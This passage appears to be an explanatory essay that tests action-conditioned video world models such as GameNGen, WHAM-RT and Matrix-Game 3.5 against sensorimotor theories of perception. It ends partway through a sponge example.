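# Action-conditioned world models and interactive video generators as candidate sensorimotor systems

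## What does the sensorimotor theory require of a perceiver?

An action-conditioned world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what a camera or other sensor will record next, given what it has recorded so far and an action. Developers use such models to train robots and software agents, and some of the models let a person steer through a generated scene in real time. According to sensorimotor theories of perception, seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings that depends on a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as one moves. A video model that only predicts the next frame seems to lack this grasp because it has no input for movement, but one that also takes actions as input might have it.

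### Two ways of continuing a video

Two models could start from the same few seconds of footage, shot by someone walking down a corridor towards a junction. The first continues the clip frame by frame in some plausible way, perhaps with the walker turning left. The second also generates frame by frame, but it takes in a key press at each step, so from the same footage the view swings left when the user presses the left arrow and right when they press the right arrow. The two models' pictures may be equally good.

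Google DeepMind released *Genie 4*, a model of the second kind, to a group of trusted testers in October 2026. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) reports that the model builds its scenes frame by frame as the user moves through them with the keyboard. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift during a session, and that a session lasts only a few minutes.

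*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines four terms from the study of artificial agents that help to distinguish the two models. An observation is what an agent receives from its surroundings at one moment, such as a camera frame, and it usually reveals only part of what is there. An action is what the agent does at that moment, such as pressing a key, turning a wheel or sending a command to a robot's motors. A policy is a rule that selects actions, given the task and what the agent has observed and done so far. A world model, in Zhu's broad sense, is a learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes, which an agent can use to make predictions or decisions. A system can have a world model that predicts what would happen next without having a policy. When someone plays with Genie 4, for example, the player supplies the policy.

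The survey *World Models* (2026) found no generally accepted definition of "world model", and noted that people now apply the label to video generators with no explicit notion of action. Roboticists tend to use the term more strictly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) says that generating plausible future video is not enough to qualify a model, and that the standard form takes an action as input. Google's *Project Genie* likewise defines a world model as predicting both how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. Because usage varies, it is safer to describe models by their inputs. A passive video model predicts or generates frames from earlier frames, and perhaps a text description, but not from actions. An action-conditioned world model also takes an action as input. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) further distinguishes models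 that receive a whole sequence of controls before they start generating from models that accept new controls during generation. Genie 4 is an interactive video generator because it accepts new controls during generation.

The difference between the passive and the action-conditioned model is easy to write down. A passive model estimates

P(next frame | frames so far)

and an action-conditioned model estimates

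P(next frame | frames and actions so far, current action).

Zhu points out that a model that takes in every earlier key press but not the current one is still an unconditioned predictor. Such predictors "implicitly average over the actions" in their training data. Suppose that 70% of the people who filmed themselves at a junction like this one turned left and 30% turned right. A good passive model will give the left-hand view a probability of about 0.7. That figure is correct as a forecast of footage, but it combines what people tend to do at junctions with what a junction looks like after a turn. The right-hand view is also among the model's possible futures, but the model has no input that links that view to turning right.

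### Contingencies of the eye and of the object

Sensorimotor theories are one family of action-based theories of perception, which make action, or the capacity for it, part of what perceiving is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups these theories together in *Action-based Theories of Perception*. They reject what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "Input-Output Picture", in which movement affects perception only by changing the input, as when we turn our heads to see what is behind us or run a hand over cloth to feel its texture. The best-known statement of the sensorimotor view is *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001), written by an experimental psychologist and a philosopher.

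Their central term is "sensorimotor contingency". O’Regan and Noë define the sensorimotor contingencies of a sense as "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions". Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, offers a homelier version, a regularity between an action and its sensory consequences, and the example of a sponge, whose softness one can sense only by squeezing it. (Later theorists distinguish four kinds of contingency, which matter once one asks which of them a model could capture.)

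O'Regan and Noë introduce the idea with a story about engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled underwater vessel. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials in the control room no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can still recover by pressing buttons, pulling levers and watching how the display changes. From the pattern of changes, they work out which control drives which motion and which light belongs to which sensor. On this account, the brain is in the engineers' position, because a nerve signal can be identified as visual or auditory only by how it changes when the body moves.

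Some of these rules come from the visual apparatus and hold whatever one is looking at. When the eye rotates, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the size of the movement, the shape of the retina and the optics of the eye. The image flows outward when the body moves forward, contracts when it moves back, and disappears during a blink. Blinks and eye movements don't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. For O'Regan and Noë, these differences in the rules make seeing a different sense from hearing.

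Other rules depend on the objects. We see only the front of a thing, and as we walk around it, some parts come into view and others disappear. A coin looks elliptical when it tilts, which surprised one patient born blind who gained sight after an operation. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the visual quality of shape is the set of all the distortions a shape would undergo if it moved relative to us or we moved relative to it. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it.

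Their neatest example is a straight line. When you look from the middle of a long horizontal line to a point above it, the line's image moves to a different arc on the curved inner surface of the eye. The receptors there sample it more coarsely and pick up less of its colour, and the pattern of activity in the visual cortex changes shape. If you instead move your gaze along the line, and the line has no ends, every receptor that was on its image stays on it, so the stimulation does not change. This would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled. Straightness therefore corresponds to stimulation that stays the same as the gaze moves along the line, whatever code the brain uses, and no inner picture has to resemble the line. This supports treating artificial systems as candidates, because the numbers a neural network uses to encode a frame look nothing like the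 frame, and on this argument they do not need to.

O'Regan and Noë imagine such a network themselves, though theirs moves its own eye. They propose connecting it to an eye-like input device and to something like a muscle that moves the device, then letting it learn how its input depends on its output. It would learn the rules of the apparatus first, because those hold in any reasonably rich environment. It would also learn to distinguish what it can systematically control from what it cannot, which they regard as the beginning of a notion of self.

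### The missile and the requirements

The rules hold for any body with eyes, even one that does not use the rules. A perceiver must also have what O'Regan and Noë call mastery of the rules, which they explain with the example of a missile that homes in on an enemy aeroplane. The missile zigzags to avoid fire, so the image of its target keeps moving in its sights. If the missile turns left, the image shifts right. If it slows down, the image shrinks by a predictable amount. To stay on course, the guidance system has to interpret these changes and adapt to them. O'Regan and Noë say that a working system is "tuned to" the contingencies of aeroplane tracking and, in their quotation marks, "knows all about" them.

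Then the missile's guidance system breaks down. The camera still samples the scene and the information still registers in the system, but the system no longer uses it properly. O'Regan and Noë first conclude that the missile has lost its mastery of aeroplane tracking, but they soften this a little later. They observe that mastery only makes sense relative to what a system does and what it is for in its usual setting. If the same missile were a fairground ride, it would need scary lunges that a real missile avoids, and mastery might then involve different laws. They therefore allow that even the broken missile has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies.

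The two verdicts are in tension, and the example provides no yes-or-no test of mastery. What mastery amounts to is still in dispute. The example does show that taking in and registering camera images is not enough for full mastery. O'Regan and Noë never claim that the missile sees, but they are willing to speak of mastery in machines, so a video model does not fail merely because it is a machine.

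The sensorimotor theory has several requirements for a perceiver. A machine can meet some of them without meeting the others, even if an animal seldom does.

The perceiver must be exploring its environment in a way governed by both the rules of its sensory apparatus and the rules of objects. Exploration includes eye movements, body movements, and shifts of attention.

Their evidence for this includes a device that turns a television camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. In early trials the camera stood still, and users mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. Once they could move the camera themselves, they succeeded and came to sense the objects as out in front of them. O'Regan and Noë take this as confirming the central idea of their theory. As they report it, however, the comparison changes two things, because a moving camera supplies more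 views as well as giving the user control. Separating the two would require testing users who felt the changing image from a camera that somebody else was moving, which is much the same situation as a passive video model's.

Some evidence counts against the requirement that a perceiver move. People can pick out a target picture from a series shown at one picture every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë reply that viewers may rely on a few distinctive features of familiar things, and that this is hardly seeing in the normal sense. In an experiment with unfamiliar symbols that vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved, people needed hundreds of trials to learn to tell three of them apart. The reply has some force, but it makes the requirement hard to refute, because it allows any success without movement to be treated as an exception. O'Regan and Noë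 say openly that they are offering a framework for research and do not intend their data as a test of it in the everyday sense.

**Attunement.** The perceiver, or its brain, must be tuned to the contingencies. The engineers have lost this attunement just after the monster's visit, because their instruments still follow rules but the engineers no longer grasp those rules.

The sensorimotor theory requires a perceiver's knowledge of sensorimotor laws to be practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface should distort as the eyes move over it, yet we notice at once when the laws change, as when we put on glasses with a new prescription or move our heads in front of a fish tank. A neural network meets part of this requirement easily, since it doesn't store what it has learned as a set of statements. But practical knowledge must also be knowledge of how to do something,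 and it is not obvious what a frame predictor uses its knowledge for apart from predicting frames.

The perceiver must be exercising its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies at the time. O'Regan and Noë include this requirement when they introduce attunement, and later make it a separate condition. A missile may store programs for following many types of plane, and in a sense it has mastered them all, but it uses only the program that fits the plane it is following. Likewise, a person retains the contingencies of everything they have ever looked at, but sees only the things whose contingencies they are currently using.

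A system can keep exercising its sensorimotor mastery through a gap in its input. If the target leaves the missile's field of view, the missile is still tracking it as long as the system can bring the target back into view by changing course. Similarly, O'Regan and Noë argue, we do not stop seeing an object each time the eye jumps and smears the image. This suggests that a trained model's learned weights are at most latent mastery, and that only a model running on a particular scene could be exercising any mastery.

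**Use in thought and planning.** The last condition is for visual awareness. Someone who drives while chatting to a friend can steer and brake in response to the road without noticing that the car in front is red. O'Regan and Noë say that, with respect to that colour, the driver is no different from an automatic pilot. To become aware of the colour, the driver must use the exercise of mastery in thinking, planning or talking. They say the same would be true of a machine, and they treat awareness as a matter of degree. Because awareness requires this in addition to the other conditions, a system could meet all of those and still not be aware of anything it tracked.

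### Why a passive video model appears to fail

A passive video model can learn a good deal that looks like sensorimotor knowledge. If its training footage includes enough walking, it will learn that an image that has been expanding from the centre usually keeps expanding, and it will fill in the details of a doorway as the doorway gets nearer. This is only the sensory half of a contingency, because the model's input does not record how the camera moved. A growing image may mean that the camera is approaching a lorry or that the lorry is approaching the camera, although the background will often show which. A user also cannot specify that the camera stops and see what frame the model predicts next, and can only wait to see whether the camera stops in one of the continuations the model produces.

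The passive model seems to fail these requirements. It does not explore, because its training frames arrive in the same order whatever it predicts. It is tuned to what tends to follow what in footage, averaged over the habits of the people who held the cameras. If it has no rules linking movement to sensory change, it also cannot exercise them. This conclusion is tentative because a model might infer the camera's movement from the frames and use it without receiving it as an input.

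An action input fills the gap most directly. A sensorimotor contingency links a motor action to a sensory change, and an action-conditioned model estimates such a link by predicting the next frame from the current scene and a key press. From the same starting point, it can predict different frames for left and right, which the theory plainly needs and the passive model could not do on request. But the engineers pressed the buttons themselves, and the working missile steers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sensorimotor theories as requiring an ability to predict the sensory consequences of self-initiated actions, and in Genie 4 the user initiates the actions. A model might have learned exactly how the target shifts when the missile turns left and still be unable to turn the missile.

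## How does a model predict the next frame from an action?

To train an action-conditioned model, developers need recordings that pair every frame with the action a player, driver or robot took at that moment. They give the model the frames and actions up to some point, have it predict the next frame, and adjust it based on how much the prediction differs from the recorded frame. In their survey of the field, *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) allow one further input at each step, such as a text prompt or a reference image.

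A line of probability theory connects the passive model's estimate with the action-conditioned one. For any given history,

P(next frame | history) = Σₐ P(a | history) × P(next frame | history, a).

The first factor on the right is the behaviour policy, which describes how whoever had the controls tended to act. The second describes how the view responds to each action. A passive model learns only the sum, which many different pairs of policies and responses would produce. An action-conditioned model learns the second factor directly, but the behaviour policy still affects what it can learn, because it determines which combinations of scene and action the recordings contain.

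### Atari games and robot arms

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, built one of the first models to do this over long stretches of video. They recorded about 500,000 frames of each game from a game-playing program that moved at random 30% of the time. One version of their network encodes the last four frames as a list of 2,048 numbers, changes the list according to the action, and decodes the result into a picture. The action enters by multiplication. In the simplest form, this gives every joystick move its own table of weights, so the network has one rule for how the picture changes on "up" and another for "down". (The full set of tables would be too large, so the actual network shares some weights between actions.)

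The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. After each prediction, the training program calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and changes that weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Oh and colleagues also trained the same network without the action input. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, this network predicted the traffic but not the object under the player's control, whose movement depends on the action. In most of the games, though, the two networks had similar pixel errors because the controlled object takes up little of the screen. A low pixel error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what actions do.

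*Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, 2016) extended action-conditioned prediction from games to real objects. The training data came from ten robot arms pushing hundreds of objects around in bins, and comprised 57,000 sequences and 1.5 million frames. Each action was the commanded position and orientation of the gripper. The model copies these numbers to every cell of a grid and stacks the grid with its image features. It then predicts how the pixels of the previous frame will move, and generates new pixels only for areas that were hidden in that frame. This helps it predict the motion of objects that were not in its training data. Given the same starting images, it predicted different futures for different commands. *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) used such predictions to choose how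 a real robot should push objects, including ones absent from the training data.

The squared-error loss hurt both models' predictions. When an object might roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two pictures, which is blurry. Small objects also tend to disappear. The Atari model had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders because missing a bullet barely changes the error, although bullets matter much more to a player than the background does.

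### A worked case: Doom on a neural network

A diffusion model avoids the smear because it generates one possible frame instead of an average. It learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and different noise can lead to different pictures. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to build GameNGen, a neural game engine for the 1993 shooting game Doom. Neural game engines are interactive video generators trained to reproduce a particular game.

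The researchers needed far more footage than people could easily supply, so they first trained a software agent to play. The agent learned by trial and error, gaining points for hitting enemies, picking up items and reaching new areas, and losing 5,000 points when it died. Its purpose was to produce varied footage that resembled human play. The researchers recorded it throughout its training, from when it pressed keys at random, and used 70 million examples from these recordings.

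A padded GameNGen frame measures 320 by 256 pixels and contains 245,760 colour values. Predicting all of these directly would be slow, so GameNGen uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it. The autoencoder reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers, leaving 5,120 numbers per frame. This loses some detail, and the digits in the status bar at the bottom of the screen had visible flaws until the researchers retrained the restoring network on Doom frames.

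The predictor itself is Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with key presses in place of its text prompt. One training step goes like this:

1. The training program picks a stretch of recorded play, consisting of 64 frames, the 64 accompanying actions and the frame that came next.
2. It compresses the frames and mixes noise into the next one. If x₀ is the compressed next frame and ε is the noise, the mixture is x = √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1−ᾱ)·ε. The program varies ᾱ, which is close to 1 when there is hardly any noise and close to 0 when there is hardly anything else.
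3. The network receives the mixture, the noise level, the earlier frames and the actions. From these it estimates v = √ᾱ·ε − √(1−ᾱ)·x₀. This is a convenient target because anyone who has x and v can recover the clean frame as x₀ = √ᾱ·x − √(1−ᾱ)·v.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated v and the true one, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Valevski and colleagues ran 700,000 such steps, each on a batch of 128 examples. The network learns to use key presses because they help it predict the next frame, since the frames after a left turn differ from those after a right turn. The loss does not separately reward the network for responding to them. When the earlier frames are enough to predict the next one, training does little to make the network use the action.

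Playing the game is a rollout, in which each prediction becomes input for the next. When the player presses a key, the network starts from pure noise and turns it into an encoded frame in four passes, guided by the last 64 frames and actions. The new frame joins the history, the oldest one drops out, and the decoder turns the new frame into a picture. Each pass takes 10 milliseconds, as does decoding, so each frame takes 50 milliseconds and the game runs at 20 frames per second on a single Google TPU chip.

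### What goes wrong when the model runs on its own output

The network trains on histories that contain only real frames, a method called teacher forcing, but during play its history soon consists entirely of generated frames. These contain kinds of small flaws that were absent from the training data, and they lead to larger flaws in later frames. Valevski and colleagues demonstrated this with a player who stands still. The picture should hardly have changed, but its quality deteriorated severely after 20 to 30 frames.

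The remedy was to add varying amounts of noise to the history during training and tell the network how much. The network learned to correct the history instead of copying it, and the standing player's view no longer degraded.

A rollout can also go wrong while every frame looks fine. In an example from Oh and colleagues, one version of their model placed the controlled object a pixel or two from its true position in a maze. The real object had reached a crossroads and turned upwards, but the predicted one was still in the corridor, where it could not turn, so it continued right. From then on, the predicted and real games had little in common. GameNGen's rollouts also diverged from the real game within a few steps, mostly because small differences in speed add up. Training with noise seems less suited to this problem, since a frame with the player slightly too far forward doesn't look wrong.

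The second kind of error, where the session stops matching what the original game would have shown, matters less for the sensorimotor question than the loss of image quality. Someone playing GameNGen can see where the model has put them and steer from there. If the view still turns correctly when they press a key, the sensorimotor contingency holds. Loss of quality is more serious because eventually there is no scene left for the keys to change.

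Valevski and colleagues measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as pixel error falls. GameNGen scored 29.43 when predicting a single frame from real gameplay history, which is about the level of a JPEG image saved at a quality setting of 20 to 30. They also showed ten people short clips of Doom and the simulation side by side. The raters correctly picked the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they picked it 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers could often tell within seconds because they knew the model's weaknesses. The raters watched clips and did not play, so the test shows that GameNGen looked like Doom but gives much less evidence that it responded to key presses as Doom does.

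A side experiment on the amount of data comes closer to that. A version trained on one million examples drew new viewpoints well but could not kill monsters. With ten million examples, detail and consistency improved. O'Regan and Noë expected their imagined network to learn the rules of its own apparatus before the rules of objects, and this model seems to have learned in the same order. This is weak support because it rests on the researchers' impressions of recorded play.

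GameNGen's 64 frames of history cover only a little over three seconds, but Valevski and colleagues found that much of the game's state lasted far longer. Health and ammunition persist because the numbers are on the screen. The model also appears to use rules of thumb, such as inferring from those numbers whether the player has already cleared an area of enemies. These rules are sometimes wrong. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the recordings usually shot when enemies were present. The model has learned a real correlation between shooting and enemies on screen, but it comes from the agent's habits rather than from the game.

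The researchers also trained a version on purely random key presses and tested both versions on human play. The random version was almost as good at predicting the first frame, scoring 24.42 decibels against the other version's 25.06. Three seconds into a rollout, the gap had widened, with the random version at 16.84 and the other at 19.02. Random play rarely gets far from the starting point, and the gap was largest at medium distances from it.

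### Ways for the action to enter the network

Stable Diffusion takes in its text prompt through cross-attention, in which each part of the picture computes how much to draw on each word. GameNGen replaces the words with a sequence of key presses, using a learned code for each key press, so different parts of the picture can draw on different moments in the sequence.

Another way is adaptive normalisation. Neural networks commonly rescale their internal features at each layer to keep the values in a sensible range, and here the action helps set the scale and offset. Diffusion models often use the same mechanism for the noise level, represented as a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers can then add an embedding of the action to the noise-level embedding, with little change to the network.

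*BWM* (BWM Team, 2026) combines these methods in a simulator for robot arms called the Boundless World Model. The model receives each robot command through cross-attention and a condensed version of the whole command sequence through the noise-level embedding. With both routes, it scored 63.51 out of 100 on a benchmark that averages 16 measures, compared with 61.12 with adaptive normalisation alone and 59.54 with cross-attention alone. Using both helped, but the average is only a rough measure of control because many of the 16 measures concern picture quality and consistency. A version that received a text description of the task and no robot commands still scored 61.92.

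The best way to feed an action into the model can depend on the kind of action. Liu and colleagues report that several game models feed in key presses through cross-attention but attach mouse movements, which vary continuously, directly to the image features. They also note that the more sharply a model responds to each new action, the harder it is to keep new frames consistent with earlier ones, because the action and the earlier frames compete to determine the next frame.

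### Predicting tokens, or no picture at all

Some world models predict video the way language models predict text, one token at a time. An encoder turns each frame into a series of tokens from a fixed codebook, and the actions become tokens too. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. WHAM, a Microsoft model of the multiplayer game Bleeding Edge, works this way. Since each frame takes hundreds of tokens, and each token requires a run through a large network, WHAM needs minutes to generate a few frames.

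*Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) describes WHAM-RT, a version of the approach that is fast enough to play. A large network drafts all 540 tokens of the next frame at once. A smaller network then repeatedly blanks out some of the tokens and predicts them again, starting with 55% and blanking fewer each time. WHAM-RT runs at 17 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 and stays coherent for at least five minutes, with a history of only nine frames, or roughly one second of the recorded play. Stevenson and colleagues also trained a version on just 28 hours of play, compared with about a year's worth for the full version. They restricted the small dataset to one character and chose clips that covered the map evenly, so that it included rarely visited corners.

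When frames and actions are in one sequence, a model can learn to predict both. WHAM predicts the player's next controller input as well as the next frame. Zhu explains that a policy and a world model are two conditional distributions of the same joint distribution over actions and future observations. WHAM therefore learns something about what players tend to do as well as what happens when they do it. During interactive play, however, the user's input replaces the predicted one.

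Other models predict a code instead of a picture. They encode the history as a code zₜ and estimate P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next code given the current one and an action. The Dreamer agents plan and learn this way. GameNGen also works on compressed frames, but its code has to retain enough detail for a decoder to redraw the screen. A model that never has to redraw anything can ignore the texture of the wallpaper and keep track of where the door is. However, a model that only has to match its own codes could succeed by giving every frame the same one, so developers need another training signal, such as predicting rewards or reconstructing part of the input. On the sensorimotor theory, the lack of a picture is not a disadvantage, as the example of the straight line implies.

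### A real-time system in 2026

GameNGen is limited to one game and three seconds of history. Matrix-Game 3.5 (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates both game-like and realistic scenes and can use information about places the camera left long ago. It builds on Wan2.2, an openly available video generator with 5 billion parameters, and was trained on footage from simulated environments, open-world games and internet videos.

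The main action in Matrix-Game 3.5 is the camera's pose (its position and direction). Ordinary video does not record pose, so Qian and colleagues used other networks to estimate it, along with the distance to each visible surface. From the pose and the properties of the lens, they compute a matrix P for each frame that converts points in the scene into points in the picture. When the model's attention mechanism relates frame i to frame j, the result depends on PᵢPⱼ⁻¹, which expresses how the camera changed between them.

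The memory uses the same geometry. The system cuts compressed frames into small patches and stores each patch with its position in three-dimensional space. When the user turns back towards a street they passed earlier, the system calculates which stored patches should now be in view and where each one belongs in the picture. If two patches land on the same spot, it keeps the one nearer to the camera. The network generates new content to fill gaps where the camera has never pointed. A filter removes anything that moved, such as a person walking down the street, because it would otherwise reappear in places it had already left. Four reference images help keep the player's character looking the same.

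In GameNGen, the network has to learn from footage how a wall shifts across the screen when the player turns. In Matrix-Game 3.5, the engineers' code calculates much of that shift for places the camera has already seen, and the network learns to use the result. Some of the sensorimotor law is therefore built in. This doesn't obviously count against the system, since somebody presumably programmed the guidance system of O'Regan and Noë's missile too. But it makes a correct view of a revisited place weaker evidence of what the network has learned.

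The original model is too slow for live play, and it lets later frames in a clip influence earlier ones, which is impossible when the later actions haven't happened yet. Qian and colleagues solve this through distillation, training a fast "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher". In the first stage, the student continues real footage. The loss compares its output with the real continuation using the internal features of a separate video-recognition network, so it captures more than pixel differences.

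In the second stage, the student continues its own output and retrieves memories from frames it generated. Training pushes its videos towards those that are likely under the teacher model. This directly addresses the mismatch that spoiled GameNGen's early rollouts, because Matrix-Game's student trains on the flaws in its own frames. GameNGen only approximates such flaws with added noise. Matrix-Game's developers also add noise to the history.

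The distilled student needs three denoising steps and produces up to 20 frames per second on one H100. That matches GameNGen's speed with about twelve times as many pixels, although on a different chip. On a benchmark of one-minute videos, the camera's direction deviated from the requested path by an average of 1.63 degrees on the easier routes and 2.70 degrees on the harder ones, compared with 4.50 and 8.34 degrees for the next-best systems. This measure is more relevant than pixel error because it shows whether the picture changed as it should for a given movement. However, Qian and colleagues measured it on the version before distillation, which produced only about 11 one-minute videos per hour, while live play requires 60.

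### What counts as an action

The systems differ in what they take as an action, and so in how much is left for the model to predict.

| System | Action | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Atari model (Oh and colleagues) | One of 3 to 18 joystick moves | Where the controlled object goes and what it hits |
| GameNGen (Valevski and colleagues) | Key presses | Turning, walking, collisions, doors and combat |
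| WHAM-RT (Stevenson and colleagues) | Controller buttons and stick positions | Movement, camera turns and the character's abilities |
| Robot-pushing model (Finn and colleagues) | Commanded gripper pose | The motion of the arm and of whatever it pushes |
| Boundless World Model (the BWM Team) | Commanded poses, 14 numbers per step | The same, for tasks such as folding a towel |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 (Qian and colleagues) | Camera pose | What the scene looks like from there |

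A key press requests a movement that may not happen. When a Doom player presses "forward" in front of a wall, the view should stay almost the same, and the model has to learn this. A camera pose specifies where the camera ends up, so the model does not have to predict whether the camera could get there, and a user could send the camera straight through a wall. Qian and colleagues offer an optional component that prevents this by altering the requested path to suit the scene, but it works outside the video model. A robot command falls between these two cases, because the controller gives the gripper a target position but an obstacle may stop the gripper from reaching it.

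Models also differ in how often they take actions. GameNGen takes a new key press for every frame. The Boundless World Model takes a batch of commands and predicts the next 72 frames at once, so whoever chooses the commands cannot react to anything that happens within those frames.

Some inputs that researchers call actions involve no movement. Matrix-Game 3.5 can make a volcano or a dog appear in response to a text prompt, and many systems let users change the weather. A model can respond to such prompts perfectly without having learned any sensorimotor contingencies, because a body's movement doesn't cause these changes. Under the theory, an action input must represent the movement of a body or a sense organ. A camera pose describes well where an eye has gone, but it leaves out the motor action that moved it there.

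For a human perceiver, the nearest equivalent would be the angles of all the body's joints. A model with that input could distinguish a turn of the head from a turn of the trunk, and could predict that a hand will come into view when the arm rises. But the joint angles would still describe the movement the body made, which can differ from the one the person tried to make, for example when their foot is numb.

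## Which sensorimotor contingencies can such a model capture?

O'Regan and Noë define sensorimotor contingencies by the sensory changes that motor actions produce, but they don't specify where those actions come from. The contingencies could cover every movement a body might make, or only the movements an animal makes in response to what it senses. In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) found both meanings in the literature and distinguished four kinds of contingency by formalizing the loop between an agent and its environment. An action-conditioned model can approximate the broadest kind, but it does not by itself supply the others.

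### Cutting the loop

The loop has five variables, each of which may be a long list of numbers. The environment is in a state e, and the agent's body is in a configuration p. The sensors have readings s, the agent's internal activity (such as the firing of its neurons) is a, and its motor commands are m. Each variable affects the next:

p → e → s → a → m → p

The body's position affects the state of the environment around it, which also changes of its own accord. The sensors turn that state into readings, the readings influence the internal activity, and the internal activity drives the motor commands. Buhrmann and colleagues write this last link as ṁ = M(a), where the dot means "rate of change". The commands move the body, which closes the loop. (The letter a meant an action in the formulas for video models. Here it means internal activity, and m is the action.)

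Buhrmann and colleagues define their broadest kind of contingency by deleting the rule ṁ = M(a), so that nothing inside the agent determines the command m. One can then set m to any value and see what the sensors would register. In simple cases the result is a function, s = g(m), with the body's position as a fixed parameter. They call this relation the sensorimotor environment. Its local form is the partial derivative ∂s/∂m, which measures how much the sensor readings change when only the command changes. Two agents with the same body in the same place share a sensorimotor environment, even if they control their movements differently.

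For the other three kinds, they put the rule back.

| Kind | What it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | All the ways sensory input would vary with freely varied movement | Surroundings and body |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The sensorimotor paths an agent can take once its own internal activity drives its movements | Surroundings, body and internal activity |
| Sensorimotor coordination | A pattern in the habitat that occurs reliably and helps with a task | Surroundings, body, internal activity and task |
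| Sensorimotor strategy | A way of organising coordinations that the agent uses because it is better by some standard, such as speed | Surroundings, body, internal activity, task and standard |

These definitions help reconcile O'Regan and Noë's two verdicts on the broken missile. The working missile has sensorimotor coordinations because its turns keep the plane in its sights. The broken one may still fly in a stable pattern, but the pattern doesn't help it track planes, so it is not a coordination. Both missiles have the same sensorimotor environment, since a left turn would shift the image to the right in either.

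Buhrmann and colleagues point out that most of the standard examples of contingencies describe the sensorimotor environment, such as the image that expands as one walks forward and the straight line that curves on the retina as the gaze moves above it. An exception comes from an experiment in which people wore a single light sensor on one hand and felt a vibration whenever it detected a lamp. They could judge the lamp's distance only by sweeping the arm in an arc that kept the sensor pointing at the lamp, so that the elbow and shoulder angles changed together in a fixed relation. A model that predicted the vibration from the arm's position would in a sense contain this relation, as the set of positions in which the vibration stays on, but it would not move the arm through those positions.

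### How closely a frame predictor matches g

A user of an action-conditioned video model can enter any action at any point, regardless of what a player would normally do there, which corresponds to letting m vary freely. The next frame corresponds to s, and the earlier frames and actions stand in for the body's position and the state of the surroundings. The model therefore approximates a sensorimotor environment for the body that appears in its training data. In GameNGen, that body is the Doom character, who can turn left and right but cannot look up.

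A passive model learns the behaviour policy and the way the view responds to each action only in combination. The policy belongs to the habitat of whoever had the controls, while the view's response belongs to the sensorimotor environment. A passive model therefore learns the visual side of other agents' habitats. WHAM learns about both the policy and the response because it predicts controller input as well as frames, but it learns about the human players' habitat.

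The match between the predictor and g is imperfect. For each movement, g gives one sensory result, whereas the model gives probabilities. Suppose a Doom player opens a door. Either there is a monster behind it or there isn't, so g has one answer, but the frames so far may fit both cases. If x stands for everything about the body and surroundings that settles the matter, an ideal model would estimate

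P(next frame | history, m) = Σₓ P(x | history) × P(next frame | x, m).

This is an average of the contingencies in all the situations that fit the history. A prediction can therefore be uncertain even when the model has correctly learned what opening doors does. The averaging assumes that the choice of m gives no further information about x, which can fail when the person choosing could see something missing from the model's input.

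The length of the history matters too. GameNGen receives only about three seconds of history, so if the player opened a door and turned away from it five seconds ago, the input frames may not show that the door is open, even though its state in the real game does not depend on how long ago the player looked at it. A history of actions does let the model predict delayed effects, such as a door that finishes opening a second after the key press, whereas g covers only immediate ones.

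The largest gap is in the range of movements. The function g covers every command the body can receive, but the training data contain only the commands that somebody gave. A network will produce a picture for any input, but if it has never had an example of backing away from a wall, training has not corrected the picture it produces for that movement. *Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about robots that learn contingencies by moving around. Its learning method does not assume any particular policy, but a robot will miss a contingency if it never makes the movements that would reveal it.

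All three gaps concern information, and none arises because somebody else picked the actions. This is to be expected for the sensorimotor environment, which Buhrmann and colleagues define without reference to what the agent does or why.

### One set of laws, many ways of behaving

To feel how soft a sponge is, you squeeze it. Suppose someone holds a sponge between thumb and forefinger and can only pinch. The sensorimotor environment then includes the facts that the pressure on the skin rises as the grip closes, and that it vanishes once the fingertips are further apart than the sponge is wide. If the sponge pushes back like a spring with stiffness k and width w, and the fingertips are a distance m apart, the pressure is

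s = k(w − m) if m is less than w, and s = 0 otherwise.

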